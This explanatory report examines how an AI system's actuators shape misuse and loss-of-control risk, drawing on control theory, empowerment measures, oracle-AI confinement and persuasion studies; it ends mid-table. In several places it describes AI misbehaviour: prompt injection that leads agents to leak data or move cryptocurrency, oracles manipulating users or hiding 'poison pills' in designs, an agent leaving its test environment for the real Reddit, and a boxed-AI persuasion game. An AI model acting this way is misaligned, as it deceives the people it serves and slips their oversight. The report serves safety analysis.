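# How the Number and Type of Actuators Affect Misuse and Loss-of-Control Risk in AI Systems

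## What an actuator is, and which ones AI systems have

An actuator is anything that converts an AI system's output into a change outside the system. A factory robot's actuators are its motors, and a shopping assistant's actuator is the software that places orders. A person can also be an actuator, such as a patient who takes the dose a medical chatbot recommends.

Since at least 2012, AI safety researchers have discussed making powerful systems less dangerous by limiting their actuators. On this view, a system that only answers questions should have fewer ways to cause harm than one that can spend money or steer a vehicle. Someone may use an AI system to do harm on purpose (misuse), or people may lose the ability to correct or stop the system (loss of control). The number and type of actuators affect both risks, but in different ways.

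### Sensor, policy and actuator

A household thermostat has a sensor, a policy and an actuator. The sensor is the thermometer, a device that brings information from the surroundings into the system. The policy is the rule that determines what the system does for every history of readings it could receive. For example, it might start the boiler when the room falls below 19 degrees and stop it when the room passes 21. The actuator is the switch together with the boiler it controls.

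When the room is at 20 degrees, the latest reading alone isn't enough to determine whether the thermostat should run the boiler, because that depends on whether the room was last below 19 or above 21. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes behaviour as a function from everything a system has perceived so far to an action. This can be written f : H → A, where H is the set of possible histories of readings and A is the action space, the set of all actions the system can take with its actuators. The thermostat's action space has two members, boiler on and boiler off.

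An engineer can change the actuator without changing the policy. If she connects a thermostat to an industrial furnace instead of a boiler, the same rule acting on the same readings may burn down a building. If she disconnects the boiler, the thermostat still measures the temperature but no longer affects it.

### Software and people as actuators

Russell and Norvig's definition covers much more than motors. In *Intelligent Agents*, a person's actuators include the hands and vocal tract, and a program acts on its environment by writing files, sending network packets and displaying things on a screen. Anything that senses and acts is an agent in this broad sense. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig concede that even a pocket calculator displaying "4" would qualify, but say that treating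 it as an agent would not help us understand calculators.

Writers on current AI mostly use "agent" more narrowly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition but highlights planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. In this sense, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or a body.

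A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs some of that text as commands. *Lesson 3*, a tutorial for developers, describes a cycle in which the developer sends the model a list of tools along with the user's request, and the model returns the name of a tool and its inputs. The developer's code then runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model produces an answer or another call. The model never accesses a database directly, so the developer can refuse a call in the surrounding code. If that code runs every call it receives, the developer isn't using this control, so the tutorial goes too far in concluding that the developer is always in control.

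When an AI system's output needs a person to act on it, that person is the actuator. According to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system includes predictions and recommendations, along with decisions, as outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The extreme case is an oracle, a system whose only intended output is answers to questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) is an early analysis of this design, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes it as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI by allowing it no other action. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), such a system can influence the world only through its user. Its actuators are therefore people, as are those of a forecasting system, whose only intended output is predictions,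 usually probabilities of stated events.

Granted actuators are those that developers and operators connect deliberately. Reachable actuators are those the system could come to use, whether or not anyone granted them. A permission authorises the system to use a granted actuator in a given way, for instance to read a database without changing it. Permissions to read are weaker than permissions to write, but they are not always harmless. A web search, for example, is a sensor that works by sending something out, and IMDA points out that an agent sending data to an outside service can leak that data or disrupt the service with too many requests.

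IMDA treats autonomy, the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to act, as separate from the action space. An agent may have a web browser and full access to a company's files and still need a person's approval at every step.

### What makes up an actuator's type

Actuators differ most plainly in what they act on. A physical actuator moves matter, a digital one changes data or starts a process on a computer, and a human one is a person who acts on the system's output. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* includes tools of all three kinds: robotic arms (physical), calendar and social media connections (digital), and phone calls (human). It came out of a 2025 workshop of about 140 experts hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

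*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead divides agents' environments into simulated, mediated by people, and physical. It combines this division with the size of the agent's impact to give a grade from E.0 to E.5. An agent with minor effects in the physical world gets E.3, the same grade as one with substantial effects through people. This division leaves out digital actuators, which need their own class. For example, a program that deletes a company's live database isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a human intermediary, and doesn't handle a physical object.

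Actuators also differ in breadth. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of some 177,000 public agent tools, separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as one that controls a computer through mouse clicks. A human reader is also a general-purpose actuator, because written instructions can direct a person to do almost anything they are able and willing to do.

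Actuators also differ in whether their effects can be undone. In IMDA's example, an agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it. An email sent to an outside party cannot be recalled, and a contract creates obligations that outlast the mistake. Stein mentions deployed agents whose errors deleted databases and others whose errors exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Backups may restore the databases, but the exposure cannot be undone.

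Reversibility is hard to judge in advance. Dayos, a Singapore software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored its IT requests on severity, reversibility and how feasible human review was, then let an agent handle the mildest 60% without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. The company counts these actions as fully reversible, but a password reset probably isn't if it lets an impostor into the account for an afternoon.

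Speed matters because people need time to notice and intervene. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for overseers to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. It also warns that people who must continuously approve actions grow tired of alerts and start to trust the system too much. A human actuator is slower, which gives someone a chance to object.

Actuators also differ in how far their effects spread. An industrial arm can affect only what is within its reach, whereas a message can go to millions of people. Stein observes that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model carries over to every agent built on it, and the combined effect may be wide even if each agent's tools are limited.

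### Why the count depends on convention

The number of actuators an AI system has depends on how they are counted. A web browser is one actuator if the unit is the program, a handful if the unit is the operation (click, type, scroll), and as many as there are buttons on the web if the unit is the thing accomplished. IMDA contrasts an agent that chooses among a few pre-defined tools with an agent whose computer-use tool can navigate any interface. The second agent has a much larger action space, even if it has fewer tools.

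Robotics has a more settled unit, the degree of freedom, which is one independent way a machine or body can move. An arm with six independent joints has six degrees of freedom. Text has no such unit, and two systems that each have a single output channel can differ greatly in how many outputs they can produce. A forecaster that gives whole percentages from 0 to 100 has 101 possible outputs, while a chatbot that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000^100, or 10^400, nearly all of them gibberish.

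Experts at a NIST workshop proposed seven ways of sorting tools, including by function, risk and reliability, and NIST did not choose between them. Some researchers avoid the problem by using mathematical measures of what an agent can bring about. Without such a measure, the soundest comparison is between a system and the same system with one actuator removed, because the reduced system can take no action that the full system cannot.

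Even in that comparison, the smaller action space may not be safer. For example, *Intelligent Agents* lists an automated taxi's actuators as steering, accelerator, brake, signal, horn and display, and removing the brake would not make the taxi safer.

### Five example systems

Five systems cover most of the combinations that matter. The first is a forecaster that outputs one probability, such as the chance that a bank will fail this year. The second is a question-answering chatbot without tools, which is an oracle. The third is a coding agent with internet access. The fourth is a fixed robot arm run by a robot controller, a program that turns sensor readings and instructions into motor commands. The fifth is a single model that runs a fleet of drones.

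| System | Granted actuators | Kind | Breadth | Can people undo the effects? | Speed | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | People who act on the number, and any program set to respond to it | Human, sometimes digital | Narrow | Depends on the decision taken | Slow through people, fast through programs | Local if private, wide if public |
| Chatbot | People who act on its answers | Human | General | Depends on what the reader does | Slow | Wide if it has many users |
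| Coding agent | File editor, code execution, web requests, and people who use its code | Digital and human | General | Edits usually, leaks never | Fast | Wide |
| Robot arm | Joint motors and gripper | Physical | Narrow | Misplaced parts yes, injuries no | Fast | Local |
| Drone fleet | Rotors and any payload release on each drone | Physical | Between the two | A wrong course yes, a crash no | Fast | Wide, many places at once |

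A system can rank high on one of the features and low on another. A robot arm can kill someone within a second but can't harm a person in the next room. A chatbot cannot touch anyone, but it can give the same bad advice in many countries at once. The coding agent can reach the most actuators, because any website that accepts its requests may become one.

### Actuators in a wider list of safety characteristics

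*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) lists properties of AI systems that are relevant to safety, including three separate entries on actuators.

One is embodiment, meaning whether the system has actuators, such as a robotic hand or access to a car's steering, that give it physical effects. The machine's physical properties do not entirely determine its potential for physical harm, they argue, because the system might extend its impact by using objects around it as tools. A second is the system's ability to change the number, performance or nature of its own channels, which are its inputs, outputs and actuators. A system with that ability could distort its own inputs or gain unexpected power through its actuators, and its behaviour may become hard to predict because the channels and the behaviour keep changing in response to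 each other.

The third entry sorts systems by whether they have inputs and outputs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues find possible problems in every combination. A system with outputs but no inputs could still influence whoever observes it, and their example is an automated philosopher that produces convincing arguments for suicide. A system with inputs but no outputs might learn from what it receives that its environment is artificial, and seek access to the outside world. These thought experiments show only that the danger is conceivable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grant that restricted channels in general may appear safer, but add that this intuition "requires deeper analysis".

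Keeping the entries separate shows a difference between systems that matters a good deal for loss of control. The robot arm, bolted to a factory floor with fixed software, scores high on embodiment but has no power over its own channels. The coding agent has no body, but it can write a new tool and run it. An inventory of the actuators each system has today would miss this difference.

### Misuse and loss of control

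Misuse is harm that someone, not necessarily the system's owner, deliberately causes with an AI system. Stein includes cases in which criminals manipulated other people's agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency, sometimes by planting instructions in material the agent would read. Planted instructions work only if the agent comes across them, which is more likely on the open web, and has a tool to carry them out. Removing actuators prevents the agent from carrying out the instructions, but whether it comes across them depends on its sensors.

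Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop what an AI system does. The nearest entry in the 2019 survey is the operator's ability to intervene, which covers halting the system, modifying it and updating its goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* states that full autonomy entails the loss of control by the principal, the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. But under the definition used here, an operator who has stopped supervising an agent and can still switch it off has not lost control.

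A lot of harm is neither misuse nor loss of control. If an agent deletes a database by mistake and its operators then shut the agent down, the harm is an accident. Careless use is not misuse, because nobody intended the harm.

People act as actuators differently in misuse and in loss of control. Someone who wants to do harm acts on a chatbot's answer willingly and may supply the labor and money that the chatbot lacks. For an oracle to get out of control through its users, they would have to act against their own interests, most likely without noticing. Stein says that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot act itself. How reassuring that is depends on what deceived users would do.

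The report makes two claims, both of which assume other things are equal. The first is that people have fewer ways to misuse a system to do harm if its actuators are fewer and narrower. The second is that there are fewer ways for people to lose the power to correct, limit or stop a system if it has or can reach fewer actuators, and if the effects of those actuators are slower, more local and more reversible.

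## How to measure what a set of actuators can bring about

An engineer can count the different outputs a system can produce instead of counting its actuators. This output variety is usually measured in bits. A system with N possible outputs has log₂ N bits of variety, so each extra bit doubles the number of outputs.

### Output variety

A yes/no answer has two possible values, or 1 bit, and a forecast in whole percentages has 101, or about 6.7 bits. A chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models write in), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 100,000^1,000 possible values, or about 16,600 bits. The output of a machine that moves continuously is more naturally measured as a rate. A robot with 30 joints that takes an 8-bit command for each joint 50 times a second outputs 30 × 8 × 50 = 12,000 bits a second, which exceeds the chatbot's total in under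 1.5 seconds.

Both of the large figures are upper limits, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish and a heavy arm can't follow every change in its commands. Two streams of commands that differ for a fiftieth of a second leave the arm in almost the same place. Small figures can mislead too, because bits add up over repeated outputs. A system that has answered 1,000 yes/no questions has put out 1,000 bits.

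Output variety limits how much specific information a system can pass on. A random 16-character password drawn from 64 characters contains 96 bits, so a system that can only answer yes or no needs 96 answers to reveal it in full. Low-bandwidth oracles, which return only a few bits at a time, rely on this limit. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much harm the output can do. One bit is enough to start a war if a yes/no output is connected to a missile launcher. A robot moving its arms in an empty room can output 12,000 bits a second without affecting anything outside the room.

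### Requisite variety

A system also needs variety to keep things as they are. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described this as a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator, which is whatever keeps the outcome within bounds. The disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome. Here is a small example:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
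|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

A regulator that always responds with α gets four different outcomes. If it responds with α to disturbances 1 and 3 and with β to 2 and 4, it gets only outcomes a and c. It can't get fewer than two outcomes, because no outcome occurs twice in a column. With only two columns, it can get the same outcome for at most two of the four disturbances.

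With 16 disturbances and 4 responses, the same reasoning shows that each outcome can result from at most 4 disturbances, so there are at least 16/4 = 4 outcomes whatever the regulator's strategy. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses, here 4 − 2 = 2. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If the 16 disturbances are equally likely, the law also holds for uncertainty. The disturbances have 4 bits of uncertainty, and the responses can remove at most 2. One of his examples is a press photographer who needs a camera with at least 20 settings to get uniform negatives from 20 subjects at different distances and in different light.

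The law depends on two assumptions. The regulator must observe the disturbance before it responds, because a response chosen blindly removes no uncertainty about the outcome. And no single response may turn two different disturbances into the same outcome. If each outcome instead occurs k times in every response's column, the minimum falls to 16/(4k) outcomes, and with k = 4 the regulator may be able to produce the same outcome whatever the disturbance. The law gives only a minimum, and doesn't guarantee that the regulator can force a particular outcome. In one of Ashby's tables, a regulator with four responses can force outcome a against any of five disturbances, but cannot do the same for outcome c.

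*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls Ashby's law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and warns that people who take it for an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. Ashby likewise wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, since it is about possible arrangements in a rectangular table. It applies to a real system only if the system fits the table.

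If an AI system is the regulator, removing its actuators leaves it with fewer responses, as when an automated taxi loses its brake. But when people are the regulators and the system's actions are the disturbances, removing actuators leaves people with fewer disturbances to counter. Overseers with 4 countermeasures against 16 kinds of harmful action face at least 4 kinds of outcome, whereas against 4 kinds of action they might be able to hold the outcome to one. These minimums assume that a given countermeasure leads to a different outcome for each kind of action. An off switch that works in time against all 16 doesn't fit that assumption, because it leads to the same outcome every time, so overseers need no other countermeasure. It isn't enough if some of the actions do irreversible damage before anyone can press it.

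Ashby also showed that if a regulator can hold any chosen outcome, whoever chooses the outcome has complete control, so the variety that makes a system reliable for its owner also makes it just as useful to someone who hijacks it.

### Controllability

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers such as the positions and speeds of its joints. In the simplest models, the state changes from one step to the next by the rule

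x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) is the list of inputs from the actuators. The matrix A describes how the state develops by itself, and the matrix B describes where the inputs enter. The system is controllable if, for every target state, some series of inputs takes it there from zero. To test this for a system with n state variables, an engineer writes the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when n of these columns are independent, meaning that none of the n is a combination of the others.

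Imagine three water tanks in a row. Every minute each tank empties, with half of its water running into the next tank and half draining away, and an operator can add water only to the first. The three columns are B = (1, 0, 0), AB = (0, ½, 0) and A²B = (0, 0, ¼). They are independent, so a single actuator controls all three tanks. To finish with one litre in each tank, the operator adds 4 litres in the first minute, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. (The test also allows negative inputs, as if the operator could draw water off.)

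If three tanks have no leaks and no pipes between them, each level stays the same until someone changes it. A therefore leaves every state as it is, so AB and A²B equal B and add no independent columns. If one tap feeds all three tanks equally, their levels rise together, and no series of inputs can fill one while the others stay empty. The operator needs three taps to control the levels separately.

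Both systems have three states, but one needs a single actuator and the other needs three because their tanks are connected differently. An inventory of actuators leaves out these connections. Quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors, also have fewer actuators than degrees of freedom but can still fly to any point in a room.

Controllability also affects what testers can find out. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) shows that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely controllable and completely observable. A tester who sends commands to a machine and records its responses may therefore miss a part that is malfunctioning. *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) attributes many inaccurate stability analyses of the time to a failure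 to account for every part of a system's response.

### The fewest inputs and what they cost

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, give a method for finding the fewest inputs that can control a whole network, such as a food web or a power grid. The method pairs nodes along the links so that each node steers at most one other and is steered by at most one other. Every node left without a partner to steer it needs its own input. A chain needs only one input, at its first node. In a star, where one hub influences ten outer nodes, the hub can steer only one of them, so the network needs ten inputs, one for the hub and nine for the remaining outer nodes. Liu and colleagues found that the number of inputs depends mainly on how many links each node has. Sparse networks with unevenly spread links need the most inputs, while dense networks with evenly spread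 links need few.

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) accept the mathematics but object to the model's assumption that a node keeps its value forever when nothing influences it. Real nodes mostly fade without input, as when molecules break down or a neuron returns to its resting activity. If each node fades at a different rate, a single input connected to enough nodes can control almost any network.

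For example, three separate metal blocks start at room temperature and share a device that heats or cools them all by the same amount. Each minute, they keep 90%, 60% and 30% of their difference from room temperature. If the operator heats them by about 5.56 degrees, cools them by 5 degrees a minute later and heats them by 1 degree a minute after that, the first block ends up one degree above room temperature and the other two end up back at room temperature. The shared device can warm only the first block because the effects of the earlier heating and cooling have faded by different amounts in each block.

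Cowan and colleagues accept that one input is enough mathematically, but they say this conclusion is neither reasonable nor practical and casts doubt on this way of applying the theory. They concede that treating nodes as if they never faded can be reasonable when control is much faster than the fading.

A yes/no test of controllability ignores the size of the inputs. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) measures that size as energy, the sum of the squared inputs needed to reach the most difficult state at a fixed distance. Its example is the chain above, which passes Kalman's test at any length. To get one litre into the last of three tanks, the operator must add 4 litres to the first. With ten tanks she must add 512 litres, and with thirty tanks she must add more than 500 million, so nobody could operate a chain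 that long.

They also give a bound for stable networks in which influence runs equally in both directions. With n nodes, m of them under direct control, and activity that shrinks to at most a fraction μ of its size at each step, the energy in the worst case is at least

(1 − μ²) / μ^(2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1))

where ⌈n/m⌉ is n/m rounded up. For 100 nodes and μ = 0.9, one control node needs an energy of at least 220 million. With ten control nodes the bound falls to 1.3. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, likewise find that control energy depends strongly on the number of driven nodes, and that control is energetically feasible if every node has an input.

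Removing actuators can therefore leave every outcome possible in principle but make most of them infeasible in practice. This is the best mathematical support for the idea that fewer actuators make a system safer, but it comes from linear models, in which twice the effect takes twice the input. Computer networks don't work like that, because one stolen administrator's password may give access to ten thousand machines as easily as to one.

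### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, considered measuring an agent's control by how many actions it can perform, and rejected the idea because different actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They treat the path from an agent's actuators through its environment to its sensors as a communication channel, and define empowerment as the channel's capacity:

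E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all probabilities p(aⁿ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, and S is the sensor reading after the last one. I is mutual information, the average number of bits the reading provides about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

Suppose that two buttons open the same door, and that an agent can press either button or neither. The agent has three actions, but the door ends up either open or closed, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Removing one button leaves it at 1 bit, and removing both reduces it to zero. If each button opened its own door, the three actions would have three different results, and the empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment also depends on reliability, so a single button that works half the time gives only 0.32 bits.

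Klyubin and colleagues found a similar surplus of actions in a simulation. An agent on a grid sensed the rough direction of a signal as one of 16 readings, which capped its empowerment at 4 bits. An evolutionary algorithm could give the agent up to ten different moves. Near the source of the signal, four moves were enough to reach the cap within four steps. Twenty cells away, the agent couldn't travel far enough in four steps to change the signal's direction much, and the algorithm produced two or three moves and an empowerment of 2.8 bits. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, four moves were enough to reach the cap at every location they tested.

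Defining empowerment by the agent's own sensors is a problem for safety assessment. A blind machine that is knocking down a building has no empowerment by this definition, because it perceives none of the damage. Klyubin and colleagues allow other variables that depend on the actions to replace the sensor reading, so an assessor could use the condition of the building or the balances of a bank's accounts. She would still have to judge the stakes separately, because the choice to open a door or leave it shut counts as 1 bit whether the door leads to a broom cupboard or a vault.

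### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

Nobody can list every action and every page available to a language model that browses the web, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from records of what agents did. Its program, EELMA, turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as one. EELMA then estimates how much better a later observation can be predicted from the current situation and the agent's action together than from the situation alone. The result is "effective" empowerment, which is averaged over the choices the agent actually makes instead of maximised over all possible choices. In small text games, where the true values could be calculated, the estimates ranked situations in a similar order to the true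 values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

The same actuators can give very different amounts of control. In one of the games, agents moved around a grid of boxes. When Song and colleagues stopped telling them to reason before acting, the agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, even though the permitted moves were the same. An assessor who measures a weak model with a given set of tools will therefore underestimate what a stronger model could do with them.

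Song and colleagues also tested agents on a simulated shopping site's administration pages after removing the automatic login. To do its task, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, managed this in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, and failed without that memory. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an approximation error. Most of the difference came from the password, and the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. The estimate was higher for valid credentials even though nobody had labelled the login as important, which suggests that a monitor could use it to detect when an agent acquires access.

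On tasks that used a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B did badly yet scored high on empowerment. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test environment and gone to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the score. The score did overstate the agent's skill at the task, but it was right as a measure of the actuators the agent could reach, since the agent was acting on sites that nobody had meant to give it.

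The estimates are less reliable when agents fail most of their tasks. In a customer-service test in which every model passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment than the larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls and received varied error messages. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't measure indirect influence over other people's beliefs, decisions and actions. This is a serious gap for oracles and forecasting systems, whose main actuators are people.

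### Harm by several routes

None of these measures gives a probability of harm. For that, suppose that a system has several routes to harm, each through a different actuator, and that route i leads to harm with probability pᵢ in a given year. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With five routes, it is 4.9%. In this example, halving the number of actuators nearly halves the risk.

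Real routes are seldom equally likely. If one has a probability of 8% and nine have 0.1% each, the combined probability is 8.8%. Removing five of the small routes cuts half of the system's actuators but lowers the combined probability only to 8.4%. Removing just the large route lowers it to 0.9%.

The formula assumes that closing one route doesn't change the probability of the others. If one route is closed, a person who wants to do harm may put more effort into another, which raises its probability. Some actuators also lower the risk from others, as a taxi's brake lowers the risk from its accelerator.

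Independence is the more doubtful assumption for AI systems. Machines with separate controllers may fail for unrelated reasons, but actuators connected to one model share its policy, so a fault in the policy can affect all of them at once. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty policy does one unit of harm through each actuator. The chance of harm is then 1% whether the system has one actuator or ten, but the harm is ten times as great with ten.

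| Routes to harm | Chance of any harm | After removing five |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent routes at 1% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| One at 8% and nine at 0.1%, independent | 8.8% | 8.4%, if the five are small ones |
| Ten routes behind one policy, faulty with 1% probability | 1%, with ten units of harm | 1%, with five units of harm |

The average harm in the first and third rows is the same, 0.1 units a year, but the chance that all ten routes cause harm in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰ if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they share a policy. An operator can usually recover from one failure at a time but may be unable to recover from ten together, especially if one of the actuators controls the backups.

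Most systems probably fall between the two extremes, because a faulty policy won't succeed through every actuator. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a faulty policy has a 10% chance of causing harm through each actuator independently. One actuator then again carries a 1% risk of harm, five carry 4.1%, and ten carry 6.5%. The risk never exceeds 10%, the chance that the policy is faulty, however many actuators the operator adds. Beyond the first few dozen, extra actuators barely raise the chance of harm, but they still increase the amount of harm a faulty policy can do.

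## Oracles: does answering questions leave fewer routes to harm?

The argument that oracles are safer because their only actuators are people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An oracle affects the world only through its answers.
2. The answers affect the world only through the people who read them.
3. Readers can check an answer or refuse to act on it.
4. An oracle therefore has fewer routes to harm than a system that can act for itself, and each route includes a person who could block it.

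The claim that an oracle has fewer routes to harm is fairly secure, because giving it a web browser would add routes without closing any that depend on people acting on its answers. This comparison assumes that people treat both systems alike. If they check an oracle's answers less carefully because they think it is harmless, the remaining routes become more dangerous.

The claim that a person could block each route is weaker, because it depends on what readers are able and willing to do.

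### Safer than an agent, but not safe

In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that even a system limited to answering questions presents considerable challenges. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI systems but "not particularly safe".

The companion paper gives two main reasons for preferring oracles. Confinement removes many escape routes, especially those that need access to a factory. A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe autonomous system. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an autonomous system different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* reports a related hope, that an oracle could help researchers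 design safe autonomous systems before anyone knows how to give such systems human values.

The most serious worry is social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an advanced oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would move them. Altruistic people would be vulnerable too, because it could offer them an end to poverty or disease. Even without manipulation, an economy might come to rely on an oracle so heavily that people are afraid to switch it off, whatever it does. An oracle also gives its owner power, which the owner may use selfishly or destructively even if every answer is accurate.

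In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with genies, sovereigns and tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own, possibly towards long-range goals. A tool isn't meant to pursue goals at all, although a participant in the group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, took Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal.

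Bostrom thought that a genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, and that people who plan to confine a genie closely might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions. But he didn't think it was obvious which kind of system was safest, because each could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle can list the steps a genie would take and leave people to carry them out. Anyone able to build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI, so the restriction to answering questions lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. An oracle also leaves every decision to its operator, which is dangerous if the operator is a single unreliable person.

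### Effects outside the answers

An oracle would affect the world only through its answers if it were perfectly confined. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests how to get close to this. Engineers could build the computer without moving parts, put it in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), and surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The paper favours crude barriers because a clever system might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs. Commercial chatbots run in data centres with internet connections, so confining them to their answers depends on ordinary computer security.

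Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the idea that an oracle needs no goals. He argued that to answer hard questions, an oracle must plan how to acquire knowledge and choose one answer from a vast number of possible responses, and that it needs a goal to do both. *Superintelligence 15* quotes this reply at length. If he is right, an oracle does much more than its output suggests. Planning by itself harms nobody, but acquiring knowledge may involve experiments or web searches, which affect the outside world.

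Operators can close that route by supplying all the oracle's data themselves. They still wouldn't know how much it had worked out, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions alone.

### Answers that act without a reader

If a company connects a chatbot's output to a program that places orders, the program is the actuator and no person has a chance to refuse to act on the output. An engineer can make an oracle control a machine in the same way. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* also uses the word "oracle" for a component that a larger AI system queries, such as a program that solves equations. The larger system might exploit flaws in the component to give people answers that are hard to verify, and so carry out plans without their noticing.

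A person may also read an oracle's answer and still have no control over what follows. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the hypothetical example of an oracle that designs a brilliant new technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside. Engineers willingly build it, but once they switch it on, the hidden part works without any further action from them.

Operators can forbid automatic use of the answers, which rules out the order-placing program. Such a rule doesn't prevent the poison pill, because the engineers did read the design. Their only protection is to check the design well enough to catch it.

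### Checking answers

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, a reader only has to multiply them. Interactive theorem provers are programs that check much harder mathematics by verifying each step of a proof against a fixed set of axioms, so a mathematician doesn't have to trust whatever produced the proof. But writing proofs in this form is laborious, and few questions about medicine or politics have answers that anyone could prove.

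Users can also ask several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie then works only if all of them tell the same one. The method is much more convincing when the oracles have different designs and motives than when they run on the same model.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and testing perhaps 1,000 answers at random. The testers must choose which answers to test after the oracle has given them, so that it can't behave differently on the test. If all 1,000 are correct, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are wrong. But random testing is poor at catching rare, deliberate lies. An oracle that lied once in a million answers would pass such a test 99.9% of the time. Limiting the oracle to questions people could answer also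 excludes the ones for which they would most want a superhuman oracle.

A reader who can't check an answer might ask the system to describe what will happen if she follows it. *Superintelligence 15* argues that a short description of a complicated future leaves almost everything out. A system that is mistaken about what people value can't reliably pick out the details that matter to them, so the reader may approve a plan without hearing about the part she would have rejected.

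### How persuasive AI systems are

Yudkowsky tested whether a confined AI could persuade people to release it by playing the AI himself. The people playing gatekeepers would each receive $10 if they didn't let him out. He persuaded three of the five. These were informal games with little at stake, and they show only that argument alone can sometimes overcome a small incentive to refuse.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the British monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was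 human. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject.

The AI models moved people's attitudes about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a larger shift than any group of human persuaders achieved.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
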